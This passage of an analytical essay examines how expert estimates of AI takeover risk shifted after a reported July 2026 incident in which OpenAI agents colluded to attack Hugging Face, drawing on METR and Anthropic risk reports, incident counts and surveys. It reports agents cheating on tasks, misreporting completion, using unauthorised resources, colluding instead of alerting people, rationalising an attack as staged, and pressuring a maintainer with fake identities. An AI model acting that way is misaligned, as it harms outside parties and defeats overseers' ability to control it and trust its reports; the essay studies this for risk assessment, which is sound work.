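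The strength of this argument depends on how much sooner the virus would arrive because of AI. A year would make little difference, but thirty years would take away most of the time people had to prepare. Benthall's formula is more useful for scenarios in which AI systems dominate humanity directly. He asks who would pay to run such agents, and whether people could sabotage their supplies of energy and components. The July attack is strong evidence about the hazard but weak evidence about vulnerability, because nobody tried to cut off the agents' power or hardware.

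Benthall also discusses the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks "AI" is too broad a name for the danger. According to Benthall, Newport blames language-model agents that run for long periods without supervision and have dangerous tools. If Newport is right, the July incident should raise estimates mostly for people who expect companies to keep deploying such agents. Benthall thinks even this description is too vague, because it doesn't specify how long is too long or which tools are dangerous.

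Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure. According to Axios, he says that any guess is a wild one, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This compares the sizes of two risks, so it doesn't show whether the events of July changed his mind. Readers can derive an upper limit from it only if they have their own estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people could use other, friendlier AI systems to fight back. He worries much more about people using AI to hurt one another. The July incident tests his reasoning but doesn't refute it, because the agents were far less capable than the systems he has in mind. They were skilled at hacking but showed little restraint, and copies of the same model helped one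 another instead of alerting people. The forum author lowered their confidence in a premise similar to Franzen's after agents did things they admitted were wrong.

The weakest dismissals circulated on social media. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies to people who said that the attack was a marketing stunt, that agents have no real intentions, or that the agents were only copying stories in their training data. The police investigation and the pause in training are evidence against the first claim. The other two could be true and another attack would be just as likely, because a model that is only imitating fiction can still hack companies.

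### Who spoke and who stayed silent

Public statements are a poor sample of what researchers believe, because people who have changed their minds have more reason to write about it. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 20 raised their estimates after July, 70 kept them the same and 10 lowered them. If half of those who raised their estimates and a tenth of the others publish their views, readers will see 18 statements. Ten of these, more than half, will report a rise, although only a fifth of the researchers raised their estimates.

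Silence is hard to interpret as well. Altman had not signed the open letter when Alexander wrote about it, even though OpenAI had endorsed it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not signed either, and Alexander attributed this to politics because Hassabis had shown some sympathy for slowing down. Staff who know the most about an incident may also be the least free to discuss it, as Greenblatt was in August.

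News coverage adds another selection effect. Reporters looked for reactions to Coxon, so much of what they quoted in September was about whether he was right. The dates of these statements therefore show when people chose to speak, which may be long after they changed their minds. The statements are also not independent. Someone who raises their estimate because of the July attack, and then raises it again because the attack alarmed experts, has counted some of the evidence twice.

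Almost everyone involved also has something at stake. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, argues that companies like Anthropic use warnings of doom to promote their models and shape regulation. That suspicion applies less to Coxon, because he gave up his job. Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which praised him as an independent voice on the industry's safeguards, though some AI safety researchers fear the position will make him less independent. LeCun runs an AI company, and Platformer's Casey Newton is engaged to an Anthropic employee. Benthall, who is sceptical about extinction, says he may benefit from people's fear of it.

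## How evaluation organisations assess the risk

METR and similar organisations rarely publish a probability of takeover. They assess the narrower question of whether existing AI systems could cause a catastrophe in the settings where companies run them. They usually express the risk in words, such as "low", and reach that judgement by looking for something that a catastrophe would require and that current systems lack.

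In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR grouped these requirements under means, motive and opportunity. Means and motive correspond roughly to capability and propensity, and opportunity is what a developer's safeguards would let its agents get away with. A catastrophe of this kind needs all three, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. An evaluator who is 99% sure that agents lack the means can put the risk at 1% or less without knowing anything about their motives.

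### Means, motive and opportunity

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. Outsiders can easily overlook internal use. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out that transparency laws in places such as California and the EU apply only once a company starts selling a model.

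METR judged motive mostly from what agents had done when researchers had not set them up to misbehave, and gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure propensity. Agents had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that seemed to succeed on METR's longest tasks. On one hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was told to use GPT-3.5 through an account that turned out to have no credit. It reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent that will find extra computing power to finish a task may have a reason to start a small rogue deployment. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

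The evidence on means was mixed. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. METR showed Anthropic's best internal models 32 plans for getting round the company's monitoring, half of them good and half bad, and the models did little better than chance at telling the good plans from the bad. A test with 32 items can't separate very poor judgement from slightly better judgement, but other results also suggested poor judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made no money in four attempts.

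David Rein, a METR researcher, studied opportunity by spending three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude model. He thought such a model might well get away with any single bad action. But doing serious damage takes many actions, and he expected the company to catch the model within days, or weeks at most.

METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

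### What the July incident changed

The July incident fits most of this assessment. The agents were trying to pass a test, the motive METR had described. Their strategy was poor, since they spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. When OpenAI's staff followed up the alert of 19 July, they began shutting the agents down the same day.

OpenAI had launched all the agents itself, so they were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But the administrator access they gained on 19 July might have been enough to start one.

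The incident did more to weaken the reassuring half of METR's conclusion, that agents can't hide from an active investigation. This is reassuring only if somebody investigates, because agents need much less skill to hide from people who aren't looking for them. The first OpenAI agent left a message for others on 12 May, a week before METR's report came out, and the company took until late July to work out the extent of the incident.

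The scale of the cooperation was also new. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign newsletter, notes that METR had flagged the risk of collusion. Yet Cotra, who led the work on the May report with Wijk, was surprised to find 1,200 agents on one message board. Evaluators can use means, motive and opportunity to check whether the conditions for an incident are present, but not to predict how many agents will act at once. Someone who believed the May report therefore had good reason to revise their view of how agents behave in groups, but little reason to change their mind about what agents want.

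### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Companies also assess their own models, and Anthropic is one of the few organisations to have assessed roughly the same type of risk before and after July. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. In August 2026 the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The size of the increase is unclear because the ratings are verbal. It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack caused it, because the new rating covered February to July, when Anthropic's models were also becoming more capable.

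Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that Anthropic doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the report's case depends heavily on the earlier claims.

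In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

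They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. If the methods could easily miss it, a clean result is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that Anthropic's checks would come out clean 90% of the time if it is and 95% of the time if it isn't. A clean result would then lower the reader's estimate only from 10% to 9.5%.

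METR's agreement has its own limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Safeguards at other companies are no more reassuring. According to METR's *Updates*, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in the same month.

### Why a judgement based on limited capability expires

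Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that today's models have the means to cause a catastrophe, a 50% chance that they have a motive if they have the means, and a 50% chance that they have an opportunity if they have both. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If the chance of having the means is 60% for next year's models, the risk rises to 15%, even though the models behave no worse and the safeguards are no weaker.

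An evaluator can therefore keep today's risk rating unchanged after an incident and still become much more worried about the future. If the July attack raises the motive figure from 50% to 80%, today's risk rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, and both may be rated "low", but next year's risk rises from 15% to 24%.

Evaluators are finding it harder to measure what models can do. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The models had already outgrown most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.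 It relied partly on the general trend and on what Anthropic told it to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

By November METR was less sure where the limit had been. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. Two weeks later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that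 these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Such judgements can be out of date by the time they appear. METR's misalignment review, published on 20 October, covered Anthropic's models as of July. Four weeks earlier, METR had published the results of its tests on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

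### How typical was the July attack?

The less evaluators can rely on agents' limited capability, the more agents' motives matter, and one way to study motives is to count how often agents misbehave. METR's May report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR drew the incidents from companies' public documents, private reports and its own tests, and scored them by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how hard it tried to avoid detection. The incidents show that agents at several companies had broken out of test environments or hidden their actions before July, but nobody can calculate how often this happened because the total number of runs is unknown.

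Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, adds that those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search also found the four known cases again, but a search that misses half of all cases would still find all four one time in 16.

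The rate was far higher in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the institute's 43 runs of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

| What the count covers | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK tests of Mythos 5, with internet access | 9 of 43 runs | 21% |
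| OpenAI agents in the July test that attacked Hugging Face | about 700 of at least 20,000 agents | at most 3.5% |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The counts use different thresholds for what is serious, but most of the gap comes from the denominators. The UK institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Only about 2% of the transcripts in Anthropic's wider search showed possible signs of internet access, so in most of the others the model probably had no chance to attack anyone.

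A forecaster needs to know how many runs gave an agent both a route to a real target and something to gain by using it, but none of these counts includes that number. The number matters because companies run agents so often that even a tiny rate can produce many incidents. At a rate of one bad run in 23,500, a company that carried out ten million comparable runs a year should expect over 400 bad ones.

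The number of incidents is also uncertain. CNAS (2026), another think tank, notes that incidents inside a company's own systems can stay hidden. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the July incident as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. But the fourth incident that Anthropic found, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outsider's systems, happened in January and did not become public until September.

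IST grades incidents by type instead of counting them. It looks for indicators such as deception, manipulation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and uses a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental loss of control). It placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at Level 2 because the agents had reached real systems and had all acquired resources without permission. IST found the UK case the most worrying, in which an agent created fake identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

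These levels describe severity, not the probability of a takeover. They give the same grade to a few agents that strayed out of a badly configured test as to hundreds that organised an attack, although that difference matters a great deal when estimating the probability of a takeover. IST made its assessment on 6 August, before METR published the details of how the agents in the attack cooperated.

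IST also found that in every incident some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. In each case, the agents seemed to be trying to complete a task or make it look complete. The July attack therefore had fairly typical causes and conditions, but it involved an exceptional number of agents.

### Which answers would move an estimate most

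Incident counts don't show why incidents happen, and public databases rarely contain enough detail to explain them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that companies report to these databases voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

On 28 July METR proposed that independent researchers should lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. They would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether copies colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for causes, checking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. To find out, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts,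 interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove some of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, whereas its staff had six days at OpenAI and could not rerun the main model.

Investigators learn most from questions whose answers depend on which explanation of an incident is true. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 70% chance that the July behaviour came from a narrow training mistake and a 30% chance that it reflects a general disposition in models of this kind. She puts the chance of a takeover at 5% in the first case and 25% in the second, which makes 11% overall. Investigators then rerun the model with solvable tasks and clear limits. She thinks the attacks are 80% likely to stop if the cause was a narrow mistake, but only 20% likely if it was a general disposition. If they stop, her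 estimate falls to about 7%, and if they continue, it rises to about 18%. Learning which server the agents entered first would hardly change her estimate, because any answer would be about equally likely under either explanation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In one case that IST describes, Claude recognised that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and that this was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. If Claude sincerely believed this, accurate information about its surroundings might prevent a repeat. Such information will help much less if Claude adopted the belief because it allowed the task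 to be finished, and the same fault could then appear wherever a rule prevents a model from reaching its goal.

Whether a fix removes the cause of the misbehaviour may matter most in the longer term, because it affects every later model. A better score on an alignment test would not prove that the cause was gone. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game such tests. Investigators would have to test the corrected model in situations unlike those its developer used to train it.

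Evaluation organisations can investigate an incident only if the company agrees. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the July incident, and that, as far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony. Without one, companies can refuse to be investigated, and those with the most alarming records have the most reason to do so. A series of reassuring investigations would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

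## Surveys and forecasting panels before and after the incident

Evaluation organisations mostly describe risk in words. Surveys and forecasting panels collect numerical estimates from many people, so they could show whether experts as a group became more worried after July 2026. To measure that, researchers need to ask the same people the same question before and after the incident. Several good surveys took place in the first half of 2026, but those published after July are hard to compare with them.

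### What experts expected before July

The best baseline comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The panel includes experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The number who answer varies, and *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

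The ninth wave of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and closed almost six weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated, under two scenarios, the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of the world's population within a single five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

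| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Raising an estimate from 2% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, which is roughly how much the median expert's estimate depends on whether AI overtakes people within four years or remains an assistant. A panel member who thought the July incident deserved a larger ratio would need to explain why a single break-in should change the estimate more than that.

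This outcome differs from a takeover, though. Suppose a panel member puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, thinks a takeover would have a 30% chance of killing that many people that quickly, and adds 4 percentage points for other AI catastrophes, such as an engineered virus. Their answer is 7%, and if the July attack doubles their estimate of takeover to 20%, it rises only to 10%. LEAP could therefore miss much of a change in opinion about takeover.

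The two conditional figures also don't give an overall probability without the chance of each kind of progress, and the panel's best-known figures on this point are easy to misread. In 2025 the institute asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, with the rest going to a moderate scenario. The institute first published these numbers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its report after readers objected. A prediction that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" doesn't state how likely rapid progress is, and an expert could give that answer whether certain of the share or merely thinking it the most likely one.

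Experts thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, or roughly 31% and 16% overall.

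The Hugging Face attack fell far short of this threshold. It could still have changed the forecast, because panel members named cyberattacks as one of the most likely causes. But a higher forecast for the smaller disaster would not necessarily mean a higher forecast for the larger one, because some panel members expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. If they saw the July attack as such a warning, they might reasonably have become more confident that people would avoid the worst outcome.

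People who work on AI safety started from much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, and respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely and not necessarily bad.

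MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts from around the world could revise their answers after seeing the group's. The University of Queensland (2026) reported in June that the experts considered 24 categories of AI risk and rated five of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if people adopted pragmatic safeguards over the next five years. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, said that people would not tolerate risks that high in aviation or nuclear power. However, the study included financial and social harms, so its 10% covers far more than LEAP's.

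A survey from March seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether their opinions matched the extreme promises and threats in public debate. One question was "What worries you most about AI?", and the team sorted the thousands of answers largely by hand. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about it.

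That result is compatible with a fairly high p(doom). A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. Open questions like this one are useful for finding out what is on people's minds. If the same team repeated the survey after July and more researchers mentioned loss of control, many of them might have done so only because it was in the news.

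### How much repeated surveys have moved

LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, shows that a group's average forecast can change little while its members' individual forecasts change a great deal. For the first time, the institute repeated a question from the panel's first wave, nine months earlier. The question was about AI's overall impact by 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

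The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

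More than a quarter of the participants changed their answers substantially, but most of those changes cancelled out. Some participants had presumably learned something, and others may have forgotten their first answers. Anyone who interviewed only the participants whose estimates rose would hear convincing accounts of why the past nine months had changed their minds.

The question was about impact, good or bad, so the rise is not evidence of growing fear. But if nine months of rapid progress moved the experts' answers by a fifth of a level, one incident might change average risk estimates too little to detect without comparing the same experts' answers before and after.

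The research group AI Impacts polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2022 and 2023 surveys took place before and after an earlier shock, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the first, 738 researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, roughly meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was again 5% in the second survey, which had 2,778 respondents and ran in autumn 2023.

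In the meantime, the date by which the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Their estimate of the risk of disaster stayed the same. These answers can be consistent because the question about disaster had no deadline, so someone could come to expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

A stable median also doesn't prove that few people changed their minds. If everyone who had answered above 5% had doubled their estimate, the median would still have been 5%. People like round numbers, so a researcher who moved from 4% to 6% might well have written 5% both times. AI Impacts mostly reached different people in 2023, so it could not count how many individuals had moved in each direction. These surveys concern the release of a popular product, and they offer little guide to how researchers reacted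 three years later to AI agents that attacked a company.

Critics have also attacked the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction, and reports the view that speculative dangers distract from present ones such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the group used four different wordings and that every respondent who finished the survey saw two of them. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. This is a good answer to the charge that the result depends on one odd phrase, but a weaker answer to people who think that asking about extinction at all makes it seem more likely, since all four wordings do that.

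### What came out after July

LEAP's tenth wave closed on 7 July, the day OpenAI started the hacking test and two weeks before it confirmed that its models were responsible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* shows that this wave covered the benefits of AI, including longer lives and faster economic growth. The wave therefore adds nothing to the baseline for risk, and Wave 9 remains the natural "before" measurement for anyone who repeats its questions with the same panel.

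In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

This is the closest thing to a measure of researchers' opinion in the autumn, but it measures what they want done rather than how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who has put the chance of catastrophe at 5% for years might have opposed a slowdown in June because it seemed impossible, and supported one in November because many colleagues had called for it. Another might have become more frightened but still opposed a slowdown, thinking it would hand the lead to a less careful company. Showing that researchers revised their estimates would require earlier answers from the same people, preferably with probabilities.

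Another survey, published in September, covered national security staff. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that most respondents expect AI systems close to human-level general intelligence within a few years, and that they are very confident AI will operate outside human control within ten years. "Outside human control" could describe a permanent takeover or the five days in July when nobody was steering OpenAI's agents, so the finding can't be compared with an estimate of takeover risk. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) says that recent incidents had made its concern more pressing. That is a reason for doing a survey, but it doesn't show whether the respondents' own views had changed.

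Polls of the American public also appeared in September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither poll is a substitute for a survey of experts. In LEAP's ninth wave, the public considered a major AI disaster about half as likely as superforecasters did, so the two groups may well react differently to the same news.

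### Forecasting platforms

Unlike surveys, public forecasting sites record people's estimates continuously. On Metaculus, where volunteers submit probabilities and the site combines them, anyone can see how a forecast changed from one day to the next. Forecasts on a long-running question about AI catastrophe would be most informative around 21 July, when OpenAI confirmed its role, and 26 August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports. A jump within a day or two of either date would be hard to attribute to gradual progress in AI.

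Questions written after an incident can't be used for a before-and-after comparison, because they have no earlier forecasts. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) concerns whether the agents copied any OpenAI model weights out of the company. In early September, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. The question matters for takeover risk because agents with a copy of their own weights could run beyond OpenAI's reach. But the forecast combines the chance that the agents copied weights with the chance that, if they did, somebody confirms it in time. A 7% forecast could reflect a 10% chance of copying and a 70% chance of confirmation, or a 35% chance of copying and a 20% chance of confirmation.

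The combined forecast on a long-running question can rise after an incident without any earlier forecaster changing their mind, if the incident draws worried newcomers to the site. The forecast can also be slow to react, because it may still count someone who submitted 3% in March and never came back. Forecasters also have little to gain from correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to score their forecasts.

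### What can pass for an effect of the incident

A change in who answers a survey can produce an apparent rise in concern larger than most real ones. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The people who signed up to forecast AI progress in 2025 were a different group, which Epoch AI describes as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. If one organisation had surveyed the first group in June 2026 and the second in September, its results would have appeared to show a sharp rise in concern.

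The mean estimate in a survey can rise after an incident even if nobody has changed their view, because people who are worried about AI risk are more inclined to fill in a survey about it. This bias is hard to avoid. Suppose that 80 of 100 respondents before an incident are sceptics who answer 2% and 20 are worried people who answer 25%. The mean is 6.6%. If the next survey attracts 60 sceptics and 40 worried people, all with the same views as before, the mean is 11.2%.

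Small changes in wording matter just as much. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about machines becoming able to take over every occupation, which is nearly the same thing. In research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk from AI fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the researchers reworded the question. A survey that replaced "extinction" with "loss of control" after July, because everyone was now talking about it, would be useless for measuring an update.

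The effect of AI progress is harder to separate from that of the incident, because progress itself changes the risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks rapid progress is 30% likely. Her overall estimate is 4.4%. After seeing new models over the summer, she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, which takes her overall estimate to 6.8%. In a survey, it would look as if the July attack had raised her estimate, although the attack did not change how dangerous she thinks either scenario is.

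Many experts probably revised their expectations in this way during 2026. In the eighth wave, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take human experts 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before that wave closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The employees' open letter from July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), also cites progress as a cause of concern, because companies may be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote of being surprised by the technology "again and again" despite repeatedly updating expectations. The letter does not mention the Hugging Face attack, so it would be a mistake to count every signature as a reaction to the incident.

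By November researchers had heard many other warnings. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how Coxon's resignation on 8 September prompted others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. The next day Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. The incident may have helped cause some of these warnings. If it did, their effect is partly due to the incident, but no November survey could measure how much.

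### A panel that could isolate the effect

None of these surveys isolates the effect of the July incident on experts' estimates of takeover risk. The easiest improvement would be to repeat LEAP's ninth-wave questions with the same wording and end dates, and compare each person's new answers with their earlier ones.

Matching each expert's answers before and after an incident helps a lot because experts differ so widely. The answers at the February summit had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Suppose an incident truly raises the average estimate by 2 points. If researchers survey 264 people with that much spread before the incident and a different 264 afterwards, chance alone will typically move the average by about 2 points, so they could not tell the real rise from luck. If they survey the same 264 people twice, and individual changes have a standard deviation of, say, 8 points,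 chance will typically move the average by only half a point, so they could detect the rise clearly.

The panel should keep the slow and rapid scenarios and also record how likely each member thinks each one is, this time as a probability. The forecaster who moved from 4.4% to 6.8% could then be identified as someone who expects faster progress. The panel should also ask about takeover, with or without mass deaths, since the existing catastrophe question is a poor substitute. LEAP has no earlier answers to such a question, so the new question could help only with the next incident.

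Surveys should include some questions unrelated to AI agents, such as the chance of a deadly asteroid impact. If those estimates rose as much as estimates of takeover, both increases would most likely reflect panel members' gloomy mood or a change in how they used the probability scale.

Even with all this, a before-and-after comparison would also reflect everything else that happened between the two waves. Researchers could shorten the gap by inviting a random part of the panel each week throughout the year. They could then compare people who answered just before an incident became public with those who answered just after. LEAP came fairly close to this by accident, as its tenth wave ended only two weeks before the July announcement. But a tenth of LEAP's experts is fewer than 30 people, and with the same 8-point spread in individual changes, chance alone could produce a difference of about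 2 points between two groups of 28. The method needs a panel several times larger, or an incident that changes estimates a great deal.

An experiment would work better with the experts LEAP already has. Nearly all of them will hear the headline about a major incident, but few will read a long technical report on it. Before asking the risk questions, the institute could give a random half of the panel a summary of how the agents had cooperated and what they were trying to do, and give the other half an equally long text on an unrelated subject. With about 138 experts in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of around 1 point between them. The experiment would measure the effect of the details, which in the July case surprised even Cotra, but not the effect of the headline, which both halves would already know.

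## Forecasts of what evidence would change minds

Even without a panel, anyone can check whether they revise their estimates sensibly. They can write down in advance how much a given event would change their estimate, then compare that with how much they change it when the event happens.

Suppose a forecaster who puts the chance of takeover at 5% writes in June that she will raise her estimate to 8% if a leading company's agents break into another company that year, and lower it to 4% if they don't. The two estimates must average 5% when weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, so her forecast implies a 25% chance of a break-in. If one happens and her estimate is 20% in September, readers know that 12 of the 15 added percentage points came from something other than the break-in itself. Without the June forecast, she could have attributed a rise to 20% to the break-in as easily as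 a rise to 8%.

People also struggle to report afterwards whether they changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had run joint studies with their rivals whether beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, published *How will we update about scheming?*, which sets out in advance what would raise or lower his estimate of how likely AI systems are to secretly plot against their developers. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected similar advance statements from groups of people who disagree with one another.

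### A tournament that changed few minds

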